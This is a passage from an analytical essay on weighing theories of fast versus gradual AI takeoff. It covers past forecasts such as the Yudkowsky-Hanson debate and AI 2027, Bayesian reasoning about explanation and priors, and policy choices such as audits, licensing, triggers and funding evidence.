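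The fifth item is the most useful for judging theories of takeoff. A program that needs little computing power could improve itself overnight in a basement, but one that needs a vast amount would first need the hardware. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, and maybe one from 1996. The computing power that developers used for training doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, an increase of about 65,000-fold. Yudkowsky's view gave people little reason to expect progress to come through such an increase, even if, as some readers objected, researchers in 2008 could have gone far on their own machines with today's methods.

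The writer called two other disputes too unclear to score. In 2017 a program called AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky said this supported his view that accumulated human knowledge matters less than a good design. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools could do without such knowledge. GPT-4, a far more general system, learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view better. Each man could believe he had predicted well if he remembered only the system that fit his view.

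The other dispute was about whether a simple design could handle many subjects. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that he had argued with Hanson about this, pointing out that humans have no part of the brain specialised for designing cars. He also told Ngo that GPT-3 had shown him to be more right than he had expected. A search of the debate for "car" and "cortex" didn't turn up the argument. Yudkowsky had said that human-level AI would work across many subjects, but this doesn't imply a simple design. He may have made the argument elsewhere, but without a text nobody can tell how firmly he made it or what probability Hanson would have given to something like GPT-3.

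One commenter distinguished forecasters from astrologers, who are skilled at writing things that later readers will take for correct predictions. The commenter suggested that if people still argue over how a prediction turned out after its date has passed, it may have been astrology. This is a little harsh on two people who were debating ideas rather than competing in a tournament, but it is a good reason not to treat a score of three to two as a measurement.

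### The authors of *AI 2027* grade themselves

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues made their scenario much easier to score by filling it with dates and numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they compare the scenario's first nine months with what happened. They estimate that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

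The scenario's predictions varied a good deal in accuracy. It predicted that AI would solve 85 per cent of the problems on a standard programming test by mid-2025, up from 72, but the best score was 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about \$20 billion, slightly more than the \$18 billion predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached \$500 billion in October, not in June as predicted.

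Several choices affect the overall grade. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. If they had counted every prediction equally, the average would have been 75 per cent and the median 84. The grade also depends on which forecast is used for METR's time horizons. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace on the authors' original graph, which contained an error, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a central forecast from their model. The authors published the calculations and led with the less flattering total, which makes the grading more credible than most self-assessments. They also acknowledge that some claims in *AI 2027* were already true when it appeared.

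*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, found that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, five months of progress from April would instead have taken until late November. The two assessments differ mainly because they cover different predictions, so they can both be fair descriptions of the same scenario.

The authors also used the grade to adjust their dates. Their scenario has AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

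This is a reasonable way to correct a schedule, but it assumes the theory behind the schedule is right. In this calculation, a slow year changes the date of the takeoff but not its probability. The grade is weak evidence about the theory because Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not have disputed that AI agents in 2025 would be impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and slow to be widely adopted.

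The prediction closest to the theory's mechanism concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, AI research reaches 1.9 times its normal pace by the end of 2026. In early 2026 the speedup was behind schedule, largely because the starting estimate had been too high. AI Futures Project explained that it made that estimate before a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

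The dates moved again in 2026. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows Kokotajlo and Lifland bringing their estimates forward, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. METR's autumn figures for Anthropic imply an AI speed-up of about 1.8 times, which would put the prediction about AI research roughly back on schedule, at least for that company. Both sides expected a modest acceleration, so this hardly changes which side is more likely to be right.

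## Reaching a verdict when the two criteria disagree

The forecasts scored so far give little reason to prefer one theory of takeoff over another, and the historical explanations are still disputed. Someone might think that Yudkowsky best explains how humans outstripped chimpanzees, but that Narayanan and Kapoor have better predicted the economy since ChatGPT. To reach one verdict, that person would have to weigh Yudkowsky's explanation against a short record of predictions.

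### Putting explanation into the starting odds

The likelihood-ratio formula can take account of both explanation and prediction. Someone can use a theory's explanatory merit to help set their starting odds, called the *prior* odds, and then multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio for each prediction. Peter Lipton, who had answered van Fraassen's bad-lot objection, recommended roughly this in 2004. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people should use explanatory considerations to set their priors and, when nothing else determines them, their likelihoods too.

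Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, illustrates both with an argument he had with a friend, Robert. The two passed an empty bathroom in Robert's house, then watched from the kitchen as a shadow went towards it and came back. A second shadow came out. Pettigrew thought Robert's mother had gone past while they were distracted, and Robert thought it was a ghost. Robert may already have believed in ghosts, in which case their priors differed. Or he may have thought that ghosts, if there were any, would quite probably show themselves that way, in which case their likelihoods differed.

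Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument about chimpanzees was largely over a likelihood: how probable the human jump would have been if intelligence has no threshold. A historical fact can go into the prior or into a likelihood, but not both. Someone who raises the prior of a growth theory because it explains the industrial revolution can't also multiply by a likelihood ratio for that event.

Lipton's advice doesn't determine a specific probability for a theory. Most Bayesians accept any priors that obey the rules of probability, so two people could agree on which theory explains the most, but one could give it a probability of 55 per cent and the other 95 per cent. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has suggested that explanatory considerations might pick out a single correct set of priors, but he admits that his proposal is still limited. Others suggest, more modestly, that explanatory power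 can help people set rough priors when they would otherwise be guessing.

Even rough priors probably need correcting. The encyclopedia cites experiments in which people overestimated the chance of a possible event when they could think of an explanation for it. It also cites experiments in which people grossly overrated simple explanations. Readers may therefore give too much credit to a vivid scenario like *AI 2027* or to a one-line trend.

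### Whether a good explanation earns a bonus

The philosopher Igor Douven thinks explanation may sometimes deserve extra weight when the evidence comes in. He has studied a rule that adds a bonus, $c$, to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. In Pettigrew's example, an urn holds either two violet balls and one green or two green and one violet, and each is equally likely. Someone draws a violet ball. Bayes's rule now gives "mostly violet" a probability of 2/3, whereas the bonus rule gives

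$$\frac{\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + c}{\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + c} = \frac{2 + 6c}{3 + 6c}$$

With a bonus of 0.1, this is 13/18, or about 72 per cent.

Van Fraassen objected in 1989 with an argument he had learned from the philosopher David Lewis, known as a *dynamic Dutch book*. Anyone who plans to use such a rule will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose that Anna uses the bonus of 0.1:

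1. Before the draw, she sells a ticket for £60 that pays £90 if the urn is mostly violet. She and the buyer agree to cancel the sale if the ball is green. She considers this fair, because two-thirds of £90 is £60.
2. She also bets £2.50, at even odds, that the ball will be violet.
3. If the ball is violet, she wins £2.50. But the bonus now makes the ticket worth £65 to her, so she buys it back at that price and loses £5 on it.
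4. If the ball is green, they cancel the sale and she loses her £2.50 bet.

Anna loses £2.50 either way. Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a rule with this flaw might have benefits that outweigh it. Douven looked for such a benefit by simulating draws from an urn of ten balls. He ran 1,000 sequences of 500 draws for each possible mixture of colours, and recorded when each rule first gave the true mixture a probability above 90 per cent. The most likely time for this to happen was earlier under the bonus rule than under Bayes's rule.

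Pettigrew answers that some terrible rules would do even better on Douven's measure. Someone could wait for ten draws, become certain that the urn matches them exactly, and never change their mind. That person will often be wrong forever, but if they are ever right, they are right by the tenth draw. Pettigrew also uses a theorem by Peter Brown about people who must make a choice after seeing evidence. It shows that, given their own priors, they can't expect any other rule to lead them to better choices than Bayes's.

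But priors can be badly wrong, so another rule may do better in practice. In *Assessing Inference to the Best Explanation Posteriors*, De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025) tested several rules that give weight to explanation by using them to estimate the hidden settings of a simulated financial market. These rules beat plain Bayesian updating most of the time, though the results depended on the circumstances and the measure of success.

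This is a reasonable argument for a bonus when researchers can simulate a problem many times and tune the rule to it. They can't do that for economic transitions, so they would have no way to tell whether a theory of takeoff deserves a bonus of 0.1 or 0.001. It seems safer to count explanation only once, in the prior, where other people can see and dispute its effect.

### A worked verdict

The following illustration is invented, apart from one ratio. Suppose three near-term observations favour a fast takeoff over a gradual one, with likelihood ratios of 2, 1.1 and 1.1. The 2 comes from taking the olympiad bet at face value. If the observations are independent, together they multiply the odds by

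$$2 \times 1.1 \times 1.1 = 2.42$$

The last column below replaces the bet's ratio of 2 with 1.14, its value if the two men's forecasts depended little on their theories. The total is then about 1.38.

| Starting odds, fast to gradual | Starting chance of fast | After a ratio of 2.42 | After a ratio of 1.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 21% | 13% |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 45% | 32% |
| Even | 50% | 71% | 58% |
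| 3 to 1 | 75% | 88% | 81% |

With the full ratio of 2.42, someone who started at odds of 1 to 3 ends at about 45 per cent and still thinks a gradual takeoff more likely. Someone who started at even odds ends at about 71 per cent. They have seen the same evidence and agree on how strong it is, but the gap between them has gone from 25 percentage points to 26. To reach 71 per cent, the first person would need about a dozen more observations with a ratio of 1.1, or one with a ratio of 3.

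When early tests are weak, much of the verdict therefore depends on how convincing each person finds the historical explanation. It makes sense to publish the starting odds and the combined ratio separately, so that a reader who finds the explanation less convincing can substitute other odds. The two people in this example should also argue about chimpanzees or the industrial revolution rather than the olympiad, which they don't disagree about.

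### When nobody can defend a single number

Some Bayesians would decline to do this calculation. They apply the method only when they can set the probabilities fairly precisely, or when they expect enough evidence to make differences between priors unimportant. For theories of takeoff, the probabilities can't be set that precisely, and if Yudkowsky is right, enough evidence won't arrive until it is too late.

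One alternative, from the philosopher Theo Kuipers, is to infer only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. This avoids a doubtful prior, but a government can't decide how much to spend on safety just by knowing which theory is closer to the truth. Stathis Psillos has suggested using explanatory merit only to choose which theories to test, but he would test them by Bayesian methods, which still require priors.

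Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes using two numbers instead of one. Suppose a die has a star on one face, nothing on two others, and three hidden faces. Only one face in six is known to have a star, so the evidence that a star will come up is 1/6, which Lohn calls the *Belief*. Up to four faces could have stars, so the *Plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. Someone who wanted a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

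Two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent could mean different things. One may assign 0.25 to the evidence for catastrophe and 0.75 to the evidence against it. The other may assign only 0.001 and 0.003, and be ignorant about the rest. Subtracting the evidence against from 1 gives a Plausibility of catastrophe of 25 per cent for the first expert and 99.7 per cent for the second. Separating evidence from ignorance in this way is good for finding out what an expert means, but an official who learns that the answer lies somewhere between 0.1 and 99.7 per cent still has to decide what to do.

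### The dispute over using probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that forecasters can justify a probability with similar past events, as car insurers do, or with a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroids. They find neither for extinction caused by AI, which leaves only personal judgement.

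A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much, because it can't reveal errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. With one standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. They also argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check.

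Others have recently taken a similar position. In *Not Even Wrong* (2026), the Cosmos Institute asks what outcome could show that a 30 per cent estimate of extinction risk was mistaken, since that estimate allows for both survival and disaster. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that people can judge how plausible the futures in those papers are, but cannot prove or disprove them.

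AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a more ordinary risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. The group also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who in March 2020 described two schools of thought about COVID. One extrapolated the growth in cases, while the other thought the very bad scenarios unlikely because the world seldom changes that quickly. AI Futures Project accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating deep uncertainty as a reason to assume safety.

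Other critics say that people who decide without stating a probability still rely on one. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that those who dismiss the danger must either be confident that it is negligible or think we should ignore a non-negligible one. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also defends assigning probabilities to such events for use in policy.

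Some invented figures show how a decision can hide a probability. Suppose a restriction on AI costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50 units if a dangerous theory is true. It is worthwhile if the probability $p$ of that theory satisfies

$$50p > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 2\%$$

A government that weighs only these costs and rejects the restriction is acting as though $p$ were below 2 per cent, even if no official writes down a number. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. If the government sets $p$ close to one of these figures, its decision depends on which group it believes. But if the restriction cost only 0.05 units, it would be worthwhile whenever $p$ was above 0.1 per cent, which both figures are. Officials often need to know only whether the risk is above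 or below a threshold.

This arithmetic leaves out Narayanan and Kapoor's answer that restrictions might make catastrophe more likely, for example by concentrating powerful AI in a few places where one failure could do enormous damage. If nobody knows whether a restriction would avert a loss or cause one, there is no threshold to compare with $p$. This is a good reason to question a particular restriction. But as a reader commented under the 2024 essay, people who are that uncertain can't be confident that restrictions would increase the risk either.

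The critics seem right that a decision involves a judgement about probability even if no one states it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that stating the judgement doesn't make it reliable, and that citizens should be able to see the reasons for it. A government could address much of both complaints by publishing a range of probabilities, the reasons for it and the threshold at which its decision would change.

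Yudkowsky, who is far more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, also advises people not to use *p(doom)*, slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. The discussion in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* includes his alternative, which is to ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. One participant would at least separate the danger of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall danger, which also depends on how competently people respond. Another objects that every policy leaves some chance of extinction, so answering Yudkowsky's question also requires a probability.

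Even a firm verdict on a theory might not settle the policy. The writer Derek Thompson accepts that the economic evidence fits the normal technology view, but favours extraordinary government restrictions because AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They still oppose such restrictions, because they expect stronger defences throughout society to work better.

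### Policies that do acceptably under several theories

People can sometimes agree on a policy without agreeing on a theory. Suppose a government must choose one of three policies, and these invented scores describe how well each would turn out:

| Policy | If takeoff is gradual | If takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage companies to release powerful models openly | 10 | −20 |
| Require outside audits and safety reports | 7 | 2 |
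| Allow only a few licensed companies to build powerful models | 0 | 10 |

If $p$ is the chance of a fast takeoff, the expected scores are $10 - 30p$, $7 - 5p$ and $10p$. Audits have the highest expected score when $p$ is between 12 and about 47 per cent, so people with quite different estimates of $p$ could support them.

For example, in a joint statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors all supported independent audits, detailed safety reports and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attackers had used AI.

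A policy acceptable to everyone may still be far too weak if the worst theory is true. In a fast takeoff, audits score only 2, compared with 10 for licences. In the worked verdict, the person at 45 per cent would choose audits and the person at 71 per cent would choose licences, so the compromise wouldn't satisfy both. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but the reader who commented on their essay asked whether they should also help if the risk is high.

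Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals fail that second test. They acknowledge that promoting open models would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously for now while becoming better prepared to change course.

### Commitments with a named trigger

Such readiness is easier to trust if a government says beforehand what would make it change course. For example, a law could apply if auditors find that AI has made an AI company's research ten times as fast. The company would then have to stop training larger models until a regulator had reviewed its safety measures. Both groups behind the joint statement think a secret burst of rapid AI improvement would be dangerous, so they might both accept such a trigger, even though they disagree about whether it would ever apply.

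However, a trigger can come too late. Suppose serious danger begins when research reaches 16 times its original speed, the speed doubles every four months, and the government needs a year to act. A trigger at ten times the original speed would leave the government less than three months. To have a full year, it would need to start acting when research is at only twice its original speed.

But both groups' theories allow for a doubling, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that one company has already reached it. So an early trigger might impose restrictions even if the normal technology view is right, while a trigger that distinguishes between the theories might leave no time to act. The government can reduce this problem by hiring the regulators and writing the rules now, so that it needs less than a year later.

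### Paying for evidence

The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that people who update by Bayes's rule should expect new evidence to improve their decisions, or at least not to worsen them. Evidence usually costs money, so a government should ask how much a study is worth.

Take the person who gives a fast takeoff a 45 per cent chance. Audits are the best choice, with an expected score of $7 - 5 \times 0.45$, or 4.75. Now suppose a study has an 80 per cent chance of a positive result if takeoff will be fast and a 20 per cent chance if it will be gradual. This person would choose licences after a positive result and audits after a negative one, for an expected score of

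$$\underbrace{0.45 \times 0.8 \times 10}_{\text{positive: licences}} + \underbrace{0.55 \times 0.8 \times 7 + 0.45 \times 0.2 \times 2}_{\text{negative: audits}} = 6.86$$

The study is therefore worth about 2.1 points. If the two chances were 55 and 50 per cent instead, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and the study would be worth only about 0.05 points. A good study can be worth about forty times as much as a weak one, even to someone close to changing their mind.

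Following this reasoning, a government could fund a team from both camps, with access to unredacted records, to measure how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend paying for joint research by people with opposing worldviews.

Even a well-funded study of research speed may not distinguish the two theories until a fast takeoff has begun, because the evidence may not exist before then. A government that commissions such a study should therefore require audits of companies while it waits for the results.
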